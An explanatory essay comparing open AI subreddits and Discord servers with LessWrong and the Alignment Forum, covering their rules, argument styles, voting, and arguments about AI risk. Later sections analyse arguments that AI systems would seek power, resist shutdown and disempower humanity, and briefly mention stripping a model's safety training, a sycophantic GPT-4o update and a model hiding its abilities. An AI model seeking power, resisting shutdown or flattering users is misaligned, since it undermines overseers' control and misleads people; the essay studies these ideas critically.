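# How general-audience AI communities differ from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

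## The communities being compared

Members of the public who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) online mostly do so in large open communities on Reddit and Discord. Researchers who work on those risks publish much of their thinking on two linked forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The two groups discuss some of the same questions, but they have read different things and argue under different rules. One group may take for granted an idea that the other has never encountered.

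The two forums share the subject of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Many people have encountered a small alignment failure without knowing the term. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users to an extreme degree. The forums focus on larger failures, which mostly lie in the future. The Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) says that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced, and that nobody agrees on how hard the problem is.

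### Subreddits, votes and moderators

Reddit is a website divided into more than 100,000 active communities, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Each community, called a subreddit, is devoted to a topic and has its own rules, volunteer moderators and a name beginning with "r/". People submit links, images or text to a subreddit, and others comment underneath. Anyone with an account can upvote or downvote a submission, and these votes help decide how prominently it appears in the subreddit's feed. Votes also affect the submitter's karma, which on Reddit is a rough tally of how much other users have liked a person's contributions.

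Unpaid users called moderators create and run each subreddit, write its rules, and remove content that breaks them. Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce a smaller set of rules across the whole site. Two AI subreddits can therefore have quite different standards, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to Reddit as a whole.

LessWrong also has posts, comments, upvotes and karma, but its staff moderate it, and votes from users with high karma count for more. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", whether or not the voter agrees.

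### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong began as a site about human reasoning rather than AI. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of AI safety, started writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. He moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, in 2009. His near-daily essays from those years, known as the Sequences, are still assumed background for much of the discussion. The *LessWrong FAQ* gives the site's purpose as improving human reasoning and decision-making. In answer to the question "What's with all the AI and math posts?", it says that Yudkowsky's essays attracted people interested in both rationality and AI, and that studying artificial minds may shed light on how people ought to think.

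In an appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Oliver Habryka describes LessWrong's decline and the revival he led. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and software work and moderation dwindled over the next three years. By 2016 it was "basically dead", with about a quarter of its peak activity. Habryka blames old, inadequate forum software and a lack of dedicated moderators, which helps explain why his team has since put so much effort into software and moderation. He decided in 2017 to rewrite the software from scratch and launched the new version late that year. By the time of the appeal, most measures of activity had grown between three and nine times since 2018.

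LessWrong has continued to grow. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both forums, called 2025 the site's biggest year by traffic, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and around 65% more sessions and page views. The volume of new content more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text, so the increase is a poor measure of how many more people were writing there in earnest. Both accounts are also fundraising appeals, which gave their writers a strong reason to choose flattering measures. Still, the traffic comparison uses Google Analytics data, and the upward trend seems reliable.

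Habryka's team started the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a place for researchers to talk to one another. It shares a codebase, database and user accounts with LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. The Alignment Forum is therefore closer to a filtered view of LessWrong than to a separate community, and a study that treated the two as independent samples would count many posts twice.

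The Alignment Forum is also very small. *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that in its first three years several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, but only 50 to 100 people had full membership, which lets them post without review. These members worked at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, or collaborated with people who did. As a rule of thumb, a thought is welcome if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop.

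During the open beta in 2018, the team asked early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). The 34 people who replied gave new theoretical alignment research an average of 4.4 and new machine-learning research on alignment 4.2. Forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, got 2.2 when it had no unusual bearing on alignment. The survey is too small and old to be strong evidence about the forum today, but the low score for forecasting contrasts with some of the public communities, where people routinely speculate about what AI will do next and how soon.

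### The public communities

r/singularity is the clearest example. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that the future becomes impossible to foresee. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of eleven subreddits, describes r/singularity as a technology-focused community that discusses AI, the future of humanity and "speculative questions about technological and existential transformation". That is a fair account of its purpose, though a somewhat solemn one. In a sample of one recent month's posts in The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a third-party directory of online communities, 31 posts carried the label "AI" and 11 "Discussion", while another 11 carried "Meme" and 9 "Shitposting", Reddit's word for deliberately silly posts. News about AI companies and jokes about their executives share the same feed.

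r/ChatGPT is about a product. Someone created it on December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, and Dai and colleagues have studied its first three years in detail. They collected 137,154 posts, leaving out deleted posts, very short ones and those with fewer than two comments. An algorithm then picked out 128 recurring features of the text, and after discarding those that were generic, too rare, or about image generation and product releases, the researchers kept 86. Only six of the 86 fell outside two broad stories, one about people fitting ChatGPT into everyday life and the other about emotional engagement with it.

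Within the first story, Dai and colleagues found that users had become more experienced and harder to please. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it did not work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about growing attached to it, began rising steadily soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Users of r/ChatGPT may still discuss alignment, since the method would miss a subject too rare to form its own feature. But the findings suggest that a casual reader of the subreddit will see a lot about the product and little about the long-term risks discussed on the forums.

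r/artificial covers AI in general. The Hive Index's *About r/artificial* lists requests for solutions as its most common theme, and many of the posts it samples come from people looking for a tool to do some particular job. r/ControlProblem is much closer to the forums in subject. Its name refers to the problem of keeping control of an AI system that is more capable than the people overseeing it.

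Unlike all of these, Discord is a chat service. A Discord "server" is a group of chat channels that share members and moderators, and anyone may enter a public server. The Hive Index calls Discord the main hub for communities built around specific AI tools and around the development of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Messages appear in the order people send them. Other users can attach an emoji to a message, but that does not move it up or down, so a good explanation scrolls out of view as quickly as any other message. Servers range from a handful of friends to enormous product communities, so no single number can represent their size.

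Subreddit size figures need some care because Reddit replaced its displayed member counts with two weekly measures in September 2025 (Tubefilter, 2025). "Visitors" is the number of different people who visited the subreddit in the past seven days, based on a rolling 28-day average. "Contributions" is the number of posts and comments from the past seven days that moderators have not removed. Reddit said it made the change because a subscriber count often reflects a community's age more than its current activity.

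Outside sources still mostly report subreddits' subscribers rather than their weekly visitors, so all the Reddit sizes below are counts of subscribers or posts. The figure for the largest subreddit comes from *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), which ranks subreddits about chatbots by size. The best available indication of r/ControlProblem's size is the number of posts that *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) collected from it in a study of trust in AI.

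| Community | Size | What the figure counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | 7.4 million | Subscribers | 2025 | *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* |
| r/singularity | About 4.0 million | Subscribers | Late 2026 | The Hive Index |
| r/artificial | About 1.4 million | Subscribers | Late 2026 | The Hive Index |
| r/ControlProblem | 3,434 | Posts in a research dataset | 2025 | *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* |
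| LessWrong | Nearly 1.7 million | Visits per month | 2025 | Similarweb, a traffic estimator |
| Alignment Forum | 50–100 | Members who can post without review | 2021 | *Welcome & FAQ!* |

These figures can't be used to rank the communities by size, because some count subscribers, some count visits and some count members. A subscriber may be someone who clicked a button once and never came back. The 137,154 posts in the r/ChatGPT study came from 89,346 people, or about one and a half posts each over three years. Those posters equal a little over 1% of the subreddit's 7.4 million subscribers. The true share of people who take part is higher, because the study left out some posts and did not count people who only comment, but most subscribers only read, if they visit at all.

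The subscriber figures are more useful for showing when people joined. r/singularity gained about 130,000 members from 2013 through 2021, then 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024, so the great majority of its current members joined in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The older members had to pass on any habits of argument they shared to a group many times larger than their own.

### Definitions and hard cases

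A lay community is an online community about AI that anyone may join and that assumes no knowledge of alignment research, such as a large AI subreddit or a public Discord server. The researcher forums are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish and discuss work, though most LessWrong users are not researchers. r/ChatGPT is clearly a lay community and the Alignment Forum is clearly a researcher forum, but three other communities are harder to classify.

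Most LessWrong users are probably not alignment researchers. Anyone can open an account, and the site welcomes posts on practically any topic. Its 2023 community survey drew 558 respondents with a median age of 29, and 56.5% of them worked in computing, a field in which alignment is a small specialty. The respondents chose to take part and were only a small portion of the site's active users, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to hide a majority of alignment researchers. LessWrong still falls outside the lay category under the second half of the definition, because it expects background knowledge. The *LessWrong FAQ* says that the community builds on a large stock of shared ideas, and it warns newcomers that they may collect downvotes quickly if they post without the expected knowledge. LessWrong is therefore called a "researcher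 forum" because of what people publish there and what they expect readers to know, even though the typical reader is probably not a researcher. Results about LessWrong users in general should not be read as results about alignment researchers.

The survey's respondents were overwhelmingly male (89% by sex assigned at birth) and mostly white (79%), and two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Dai and colleagues point out that Reddit's users also skew young, male, white and educated, though they give no figures that would allow a close comparison. Age, sex and schooling therefore probably don't fully explain any difference in how the two kinds of community argue.

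r/ControlProblem fails both definitions. It is open to the public, but it asks people to do some reading about the subject before they post, so it does not assume ignorance of alignment in the way that r/ChatGPT does. Nor is it a place where researchers regularly publish their work. It seems best to treat it as a border case and to name it whenever evidence comes from it. Counting it as a lay community would make the lay side look better informed than it is, and since its subject is alignment, researchers looking for public discussion of alignment are likely to turn to it first.

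r/MachineLearning is the reverse. This subreddit is for people who build and study machine-learning systems, and many of its members know far more about how such systems work than the average LessWrong reader does. AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning*, a guide to the subreddit, describes a system of tags in which research papers carry an "R", and volunteer moderators who remove or relabel posts that ignore it. But a person can be an excellent engineer and never have read a paper on alignment, and the subreddit does not ask for one. By the definition it is a lay community. That may sound odd, and the word "lay" could easily mislead: it means lay with respect to alignment and implies nothing about technical skill. The case matters most for claims about technical argument, because a community can be full of equations and still have no acquaintance with the arguments that alignment researchers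 make.

The two kinds of community can be compared on four dimensions. The first is their epistemic norms, the shared expectations about how members should form, state, support and revise beliefs. The second is how much members rely on technical arguments when they discuss risk, rather than on news, personal experience or statements by well-known people. The third is voting and moderation, since these determine which posts stay up and which ones get read. The fourth is which alignment ideas a regular reader of each community is likely to encounter, and in what form.

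## Norms for arguing and changing one's mind

LessWrong's users have written at length about how people should argue, and the site's staff have turned some of that writing into advice for newcomers. Subreddits have written rules too, but most of those rules concern manners and subject matter. A community's stated norms are the ones in its rules or guides, while its followed norms are the ones members act on, usually because others reward them for it or object when they don't. In either place, members may largely ignore a stated norm or follow a norm that nobody has written down.

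### What LessWrong asks of its users

The *New User's Guide* is the fullest statement of LessWrong's norms. The site's lead administrator wrote it as growing numbers of people found LessWrong. It defines one way of reasoning as more rational than another if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often. Members therefore argue to work out what is true rather than to win. They try to focus on what would change their minds, and they say so when someone else has made a convincing case. The guide illustrates this with a chat message from about 2013, in which Oliver Habryka told a friend about two LessWrong users who were arguing over economics. One of them announced a change of mind after about six exchanges, and Habryka wondered whether this had ever happened on the internet before.

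Members also put numbers on their uncertainty. Where most people would call an event "extremely unlikely", a LessWrong user might give it a chance of 1% or less. The guide describes the community as "very Bayesian", after Bayes' theorem, a rule in probability for how far to shift a belief in light of new evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For example, if someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is hiding its abilities, and the model then fails a test that such a model is twice as likely to fail, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the 10% becomes about 18%. Another person can dispute each of these numbers separately, which is much harder with a phrase like "pretty suspicious".

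Under the commenting guidelines in the *LessWrong FAQ*, commenters should aim to explain rather than persuade, and should give their own view instead of appealing to authority or to what the group thinks. If they disagree with someone, they should get curious about that person's view and not assume the person is stupid or evil. The staff also apply the preference for explaining to posts. They keep posts that set out to persuade off the front page, so those posts don't appear in the default list of new posts.

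These norms are closer to advice than to rules. The guide links to two lists of basic principles for discussion but warns that neither is an official guideline. In *Should LW have an official list of norms?*, a discussion on the site, one contributor describes the norms as largely implicit and enforced by active users, whose ideas of what is good differ slightly but mostly overlap. The contributor worries that if there were an official list, people would start complying with it and stop asking whether the discussion was getting anywhere. The norms also have a practical effect on newcomers, because moderators look for probabilistic reasoning and curiosity about one's own errors when they review a first post.

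The comments under the guide on LessWrong include a small example of these norms. One reader complained that a draft read like instructions for auditioning for a prestigious club. The administrator revised it, and the reader thanked them for listening, then posted several more comments with corrections. Another reader questioned the guide's claim that the site is about rationality, since a newcomer would soon notice that most of the posts are about AI. The exchange is friendly, and people do change things in response to criticism. But it is a very easy test of the norms, because the thread was started by a moderator asking for feedback on a welcome page.

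### What subreddits ask of theirs

*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) covers 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits that together accounted for about two-thirds of Reddit's activity between 2018 and 2023. It sorts the rules by tone, target and topic, using 17 categories. Of the subreddits, 74.5% had a rule against spam or low-quality content, and 72.2% had one about respecting other people. None of the 17 categories is about how members should reason, weigh evidence or admit mistakes.

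Some subreddits may still have such rules, because the categories are broad and a rule asking people to back up their claims would probably fall under "post content" with thousands of others. But the researchers built their categories from a random sample of rules, so they would probably have noticed if rules about reasoning were common. The rules also differ in tone from LessWrong's guide, which consists mostly of wishes. About 40,000 of the rules forbid something, while fewer than 18,000 express a general guideline or a wish.

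Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found much the same priorities. Rules against off-topic or low-effort posts and rules about civility were the most common, and moderators revised them less than any other kind. They also found that subreddits on similar topics copy each other's rules about content but tend not to copy rules about behavior, so one AI subreddit's code of conduct is a poor guide to another's.

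Both studies describe Reddit in general, and an AI subreddit could be an exception. r/ControlProblem is one, since it asks people to read about the subject before they post. Still, the usual Reddit rule about respect differs from LessWrong's request for curiosity, because people can follow the Reddit rule by never insulting anybody, even if they never try to understand what others mean.

The AI-specific rules that do exist mostly concern AI-generated content. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, sorts subreddits into those that ban AI-generated content, allow it under conditions such as a weekly quota, have special rules for AI art, or don't mention it in their rules. r/aiArt, a subreddit for AI-generated artwork, forbids its users to question whether someone made an image with AI. The rule presumably prevents recurring arguments,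 but it also stops users from raising a question of fact, and such a ban would be strange in LessWrong's guide.

Moderators sometimes enforce a norm about belief that they have never written down. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI subreddit, quietly banned more than 100 people who believed that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. One moderator blamed chatbots for flattering them. In effect, the moderators had decided that a chatbot's praise is not evidence that an idea is good. LessWrong's administrators would surely agree, but r/accelerate's members could hardly have learned the norm from quiet bans.

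### Six patterns of argument

How people argue is better evidence of the norms they follow than the rules they state. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared the language of argument on LessWrong with that on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The data included 100,170 posts and 5,833,572 replies from r/ChangeMyView, and 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies from LessWrong.

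The researchers did not decide in advance what kinds of argument to look for. They started with words that express doubt or certainty, such as "likely" and "clearly", from a standard dictionary used in psychology. They then added two-word phrases containing those words, because "factually true" and "necessarily true" may signal different ways of arguing. For every pair of items on the list, they calculated how strongly the use of one predicts the use of the other on r/ChangeMyView:

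L(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

Here P(a) is the chance of drawing item a from a random document, counting only words on the list, and P(a, b) is the chance of drawing a and then b from the same document. A score of 0 means the two occur together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 2 means four times as often.

An algorithm then grouped strongly linked items, with no preset number of groups. Na and DeDeo tested more words related to thinking and arguing, keeping only those that made the groups more distinct. They ended up with 1,506 words and phrases in six groups, which they named provisionally. Finally, they counted how often each group appeared in the comments on both sites, leaving out discussion of the sites' own rules and, on LessWrong, a small amount of Harry Potter fan fiction.

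| Pattern | Typical phrases | r/ChangeMyView | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Definitions and clarity | "defined as", "distinction between" | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | 11.2% | 18.1% |
| Causation and examples | "mainly because", "directly correlated" | 15.8% | 15.8% |
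| Induction and probability | "more likely", "almost certainly" | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Personal and anecdotal | "seemed like", "never felt" | 29.6% | 23.0% |

LessWrong's users wrote more in the language of proof and probability and less in the language of personal experience, as one would expect from the site's guides. But personal experience was still the most common pattern on LessWrong, and the two columns are fairly similar. Moving about 14% of LessWrong's total between patterns would make them identical.

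The largest proportional gap is in arguments about relevance, which were about half as common on LessWrong as on r/ChangeMyView. These include complaints such as "I never said that", so the gap might mean that LessWrong users take more care to understand each other. It might also reflect the format of r/ChangeMyView, where users reply to a post to argue against the opinion in it, while LessWrong comments may also add an example or ask a question. Na and DeDeo's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

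LessWrong also had a larger share of arguments about definitions, although its guide discourages newcomers from arguing over them. The pattern also covers phrases that people use to clear up confusion, such as "clarifying question". Someone explaining what they mean by "intelligence" would use many of the same words as someone arguing over its correct meaning, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore the norm.

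### What each site rewards

Na and DeDeo also checked which patterns went with higher vote scores. On r/ChangeMyView they had a second measure, the "delta" that users can award to a comment that changed their view. About 1% of replies earned one. The table shows how far comments dominated by each pattern differed from the average.

| Pattern | Score on r/ChangeMyView | Score on LessWrong | Score in LessWrong's AI topic | Chance of a delta on r/ChangeMyView |
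|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −19.4% |
| Definitions and clarity | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −18.5% |
| Deduction and certainty | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −20.2% |
| Causation and examples | +0.19 | +0.09 | −0.12 | +23.0% |
| Induction and probability | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.01 | +15.4% |
| Personal and anecdotal | +0.29 | +0.54 | +0.32 | +19.7% |
| *Average* | *2.84* | *3.53* | *3.13* | *1.35%* |

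Voters on both LessWrong and r/ChangeMyView scored personal testimony highest. On LessWrong it earned 0.54 points more than the average comment, or about 15%, compared with 10% on r/ChangeMyView. It was the only pattern in LessWrong's AI topic whose score differed from the average by a statistically significant amount. Na and DeDeo remark that first-person testimony is popular even in subjects like physics and AI, where it might seem irrelevant.

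I would be a mistake to picture LessWrong's readers swooning over anecdotes, however.

The pattern includes phrases like "definitely agree", so some of the bonus may be for friendliness. It also depends heavily on the word "I", and LessWrong's guidelines ask commenters to give their own perspective instead of the group's. A user who writes "it seemed to me that the argument failed at step two" is following that advice, and the word count classifies the sentence as personal.

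The score for probability is more surprising, because LessWrong encourages its users to think in probabilities. Comments that relied on the language of probability scored 0.37 points, or about 10%, below average. There are a few reasons to doubt that voters were punishing people for following the guide, even though the score suggests it.

The method counts phrases like "more likely" and "almost certainly", which are the kind of vague expression the guide recommends replacing with numbers. A comment that gives an event a 1% chance may contain few of the words on the list. The penalty could therefore apply to vague statements of likelihood but not to the numerical estimates LessWrong prefers.

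The penalty also seems to depend on the topic. Na and DeDeo report results for five LessWrong topics, and the penalty in each is smaller than the overall figure of 0.37. Part of that overall figure may come from people using probability words more often in discussions that get low scores anyway. The penalty is 0.01 points in the AI topic and 0.06 in a related topic about agents and utility functions, and neither differs significantly from zero. The AI results are fairly noisy, since even a gap of 0.15 there is not significant, so a modest penalty could still exist. But the study provides no good evidence that LessWrong's voters dislike probabilistic arguments about AI.

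Votes are a poor measure of whether anyone has changed their mind. On r/ChangeMyView, comments that used the language of probability were 15.4% more likely than average to earn a delta, which users award to comments that change their view, but they had no advantage in votes. LessWrong has no deltas, so the study can show what its voters liked but not what persuaded them. This limitation matters because changing one's mind is the norm that LessWrong promotes most.

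Na and DeDeo studied 22,493 r/ChangeMyView users who had written at least twenty comments. Those who favored impersonal, concrete arguments did best, with a 32% better chance of earning a delta, while those who favored personal, abstract ones did 28% worse. A personal story may well persuade someone on a particular occasion, but the users who persuade others repeatedly mostly rely on causes and examples.

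### How far the comparison reaches

r/ChangeMyView is not an AI community, and it is an unusual part of Reddit. Its moderators are strict, and its whole purpose is to get people to reconsider their opinions. In a footnote to the *New User's Guide*, LessWrong even mentions it as a community with similar aims. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) compared r/ChangeMyView participants with their peers in political communities and found that the participants used more advanced and less hostile language. Some of the differences are tiny, though. In one community, participants averaged 42.7 on a measure of analytic language and their peers 44.0.

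If r/ChangeMyView's users argue more carefully than those of r/singularity or r/ChatGPT, the study probably understates the gap between LessWrong and the large AI subreddits. That is a guess, and the study can't show how large the gap is. A community's subject might also affect how its members argue, as the results for LessWrong's own topics suggest.

A more basic limit is that the study counts words. Someone who writes "you can't prove that" has used the language of deduction without deducing anything, and the study might miss a valid proof in plain words. LessWrong's 18.1% for deduction shows that its users talk more about proof and certainty than r/ChangeMyView's users do, not that they reason better. The word groups also came from r/ChangeMyView, so a style of argument peculiar to LessWrong could not have formed a seventh group.

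The data are also old, since Na and DeDeo published before ChatGPT's release. Since then, LessWrong has grown considerably and r/singularity has gained most of its members. The study is decent evidence that LessWrong argued somewhat more abstractly and less personally than one carefully run subreddit, but weak evidence about how either kind of AI community argues now.

### Evidence since ChatGPT

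*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* is more recent and covers the right communities, but it asks a different question. Its researchers collected 230,576 posts from 39 AI subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025, and used language models to label whether each post expressed trust or distrust in generative AI, and why. Personal experience with AI was the reason in most posts expressing trust and in most expressing distrust. Far fewer posts cited reports from the media or experts, and posts that credited a discussion on social media or a forum were rare.

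This fits the popularity of personal testimony on r/ChangeMyView and LessWrong, but it would be unfair to treat it as a sign of poor reasoning, because many of the posts are about whether a product works. If someone complains that GPT-4 has stopped following instructions, their own experience is the obvious evidence. The same experience is much weaker evidence about whether a future system would pursue goals its makers never intended. The study did not assess how good anyone's reasons were, so it can't show whether people adjust their evidence to the question.

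The model labeled only about 1% of the posts as expressing both trust and distrust. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the model identified just 15% of the mixed posts in a test against human judgments. In the hand-labeled sample, 67 of 2,227 posts (3%) were mixed. Mixed views still look uncommon, but people have little reason to express them in a short post about one good or bad experience.

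A better comparison would examine the steps of people's arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) extracts chains of reasoning about AI risk from guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast to find where optimists and pessimists disagree. They disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. The guests were prominent supporters and critics of AI, so the results can't be generalized to ordinary forum users, and the study doesn't assess whether the arguments were sound. But researchers could apply a similar method to r/singularity and LessWrong threads on the same question to see whether one site's users state more of the steps between their evidence and their conclusions.

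## How far each relies on technical arguments

A technical argument is one whose steps a reader can check only with special knowledge, so writing out every step helps only readers who have that knowledge. Some technical arguments are formal and use mathematics to derive a conclusion from definitions. Others are experimental and report a test. In a 2023 LessWrong post, for example, researchers reported removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone could download, using one graphics processor and less than $200. To check that claim, a reader has to know how to retrain a model and how to measure whether it still refuses harmful requests.

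Conceptual arguments are the hardest to recognize as technical. They reason about plans, goals or agents in ordinary prose, so a newcomer may understand every sentence and still not see what the conclusion depends on. People outside the forums have also had trouble finding a definitive version. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard argument with explicit premises and a conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) answered that people's actual reasons draw on many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction.

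Like other people, LessWrong users leave premises out of their arguments. *Why They Disagree* extracted 1,943 conclusions from podcast interviews and judged that 76% of them relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts, but they left out about 40% of their definitions. Readers will hardly notice a missing definition if they share it, but may otherwise be unable to follow the argument.

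### The random-plan argument

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), also by Rob Bensinger, includes a short conceptual argument that leaves much to the reader. Bensinger asks us to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. He argues that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

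Several of the terms need explaining. Whole-brain emulation means running a working copy of a human brain as software. A "plan" here is any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some state that is hard to reach, whether or not anybody intends it. The plans are "weighted by length", so a short plan is more likely to come up than a long one. Bensinger gives no formula, but a standard choice is to give a plan of n binary digits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which halves the weight with each extra digit. The claim would then be that this fraction is close to 1:

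P(kills everyone | succeeds) = (total weight of successful plans that kill everyone) / (total weight of all successful plans)

Nobody can calculate either total. The phrase "very high probability" also has no number attached, although the site where it appears encourages users to state probabilities as numbers.

Bensinger supports the claim with three premises. One is that whole-brain emulation is so hard to invent that a successful plan would usually involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. This is plausible, but it only shows that the plan could kill everyone.

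Another premise is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather as many resources as possible and eliminate potential threats. These steps, which Bensinger calls convergent instrumental strategies, help with almost any goal. The last premise is that people are both a resource and a threat. We are made of useful atoms, we need food, water and air that the AI could use for other things, and we might build a rival AI.

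Even readers who accept all three premises may doubt the conclusion. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one user couldn't see why lethal plans would dominate if the only condition is that the plan succeeds. The user guessed that the missing reason is that lethal plans succeed more often, so more small variations of each one would work. That might be right, but extra steps also make a plan longer, and longer plans get less weight. Bensinger's premises don't settle which effect is larger.

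The argument so far is also only about an imaginary lottery. Bensinger connects it to AI with a further premise, that machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for a restatement of the earlier argument.

People who knew the subject well disagreed about what a beginner's version should contain. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also worries about the risk, called an earlier Twitter version "a terrible framing" for conveying the basics. He thought the real concern was agents that try to achieve goals, an idea Bensinger had seemed to dismiss as a misconception. He added that anyone trying to reach newcomers should get feedback from some of them. Another commenter defended Bensinger's choice, arguing that newcomers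 often attribute the danger to something special about "agents" when it comes from the task.

### What instrumental convergence can support

Bensinger's premise about resources and threats is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Self-preservation is the usual example, since an agent that no longer exists can't do much about its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go by this name:

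- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one above it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Anyone arguing that AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such competing concerns or have too little of them to matter.

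Part of this difficulty arises only when someone applies the argument to a trained system, which, unlike a randomly drawn plan, might have scruples to weigh against its goal.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a formal footing in 2021. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s roughly as how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

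Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because power should concern the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer for most ways of assigning the rewards, and that moving toward more options therefore tends to be the best choice.

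Suppose a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. The three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the machine can get the reward of 3 only by staying on. So if we know nothing else about its goals, we should expect it to stay on.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but not what people infer from it. He points out that the theorems are about options and shutdown, while the conclusion that matters is about disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they offer little argument for this.

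He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If four Dreamland states replaced the single off state in the small example, the highest reward would be in Dreamland two-thirds of the time. If this means we should expect most machines to go and count sheep, designers have an easy solution. If a clever machine would instead regard all of Dreamland as much the same thing, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behavior, which also weakens the original conclusion about shutdown.

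Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards state by state and uses general decision trees, in which an agent has preferences over final outcomes. To model ignorance of those preferences, he draws them at random, without favoring any outcome or ruling out any set of preferences in advance. He concludes that there is at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal.

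But Tarsney also proves that we can't rank every pair of options by how much power they give an agent. In many situations, we first need to know something about what the agent wants. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The two papers support the idea that power is useful for many goals, but neither proves the catastrophic version.

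### Whether training resembles a random draw

Quintin Pope, a critic of several common arguments for AI doom, objected to the premise that connects the lottery to real systems. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Pope replied to Bensinger that this is nothing like sampling at random from all the networks that perform well. He added that humans also came out of a search process, and Bensinger himself says that human plans don't look like random ones.

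A commenter answered that gradient descent is still a kind of random sampling, biased toward some networks, and that critics would have to show that this bias makes doom less likely. Pope replied that the same description fits any training process, including human learning, so it can't support a conclusion about doom until someone specifies the bias. He also expected networks trained on human data to pick up some human habits of thought.

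The commenter then proposed a better version of the argument, in which human plans come from a distribution shaped by human biology and culture, and the plans of large neural networks come from a very different one. This version no longer depends on plans being drawn uniformly at random, but it does depend on how different the two distributions are. That is partly an empirical question, and some other commenters thought language models already resemble human brains quite closely.

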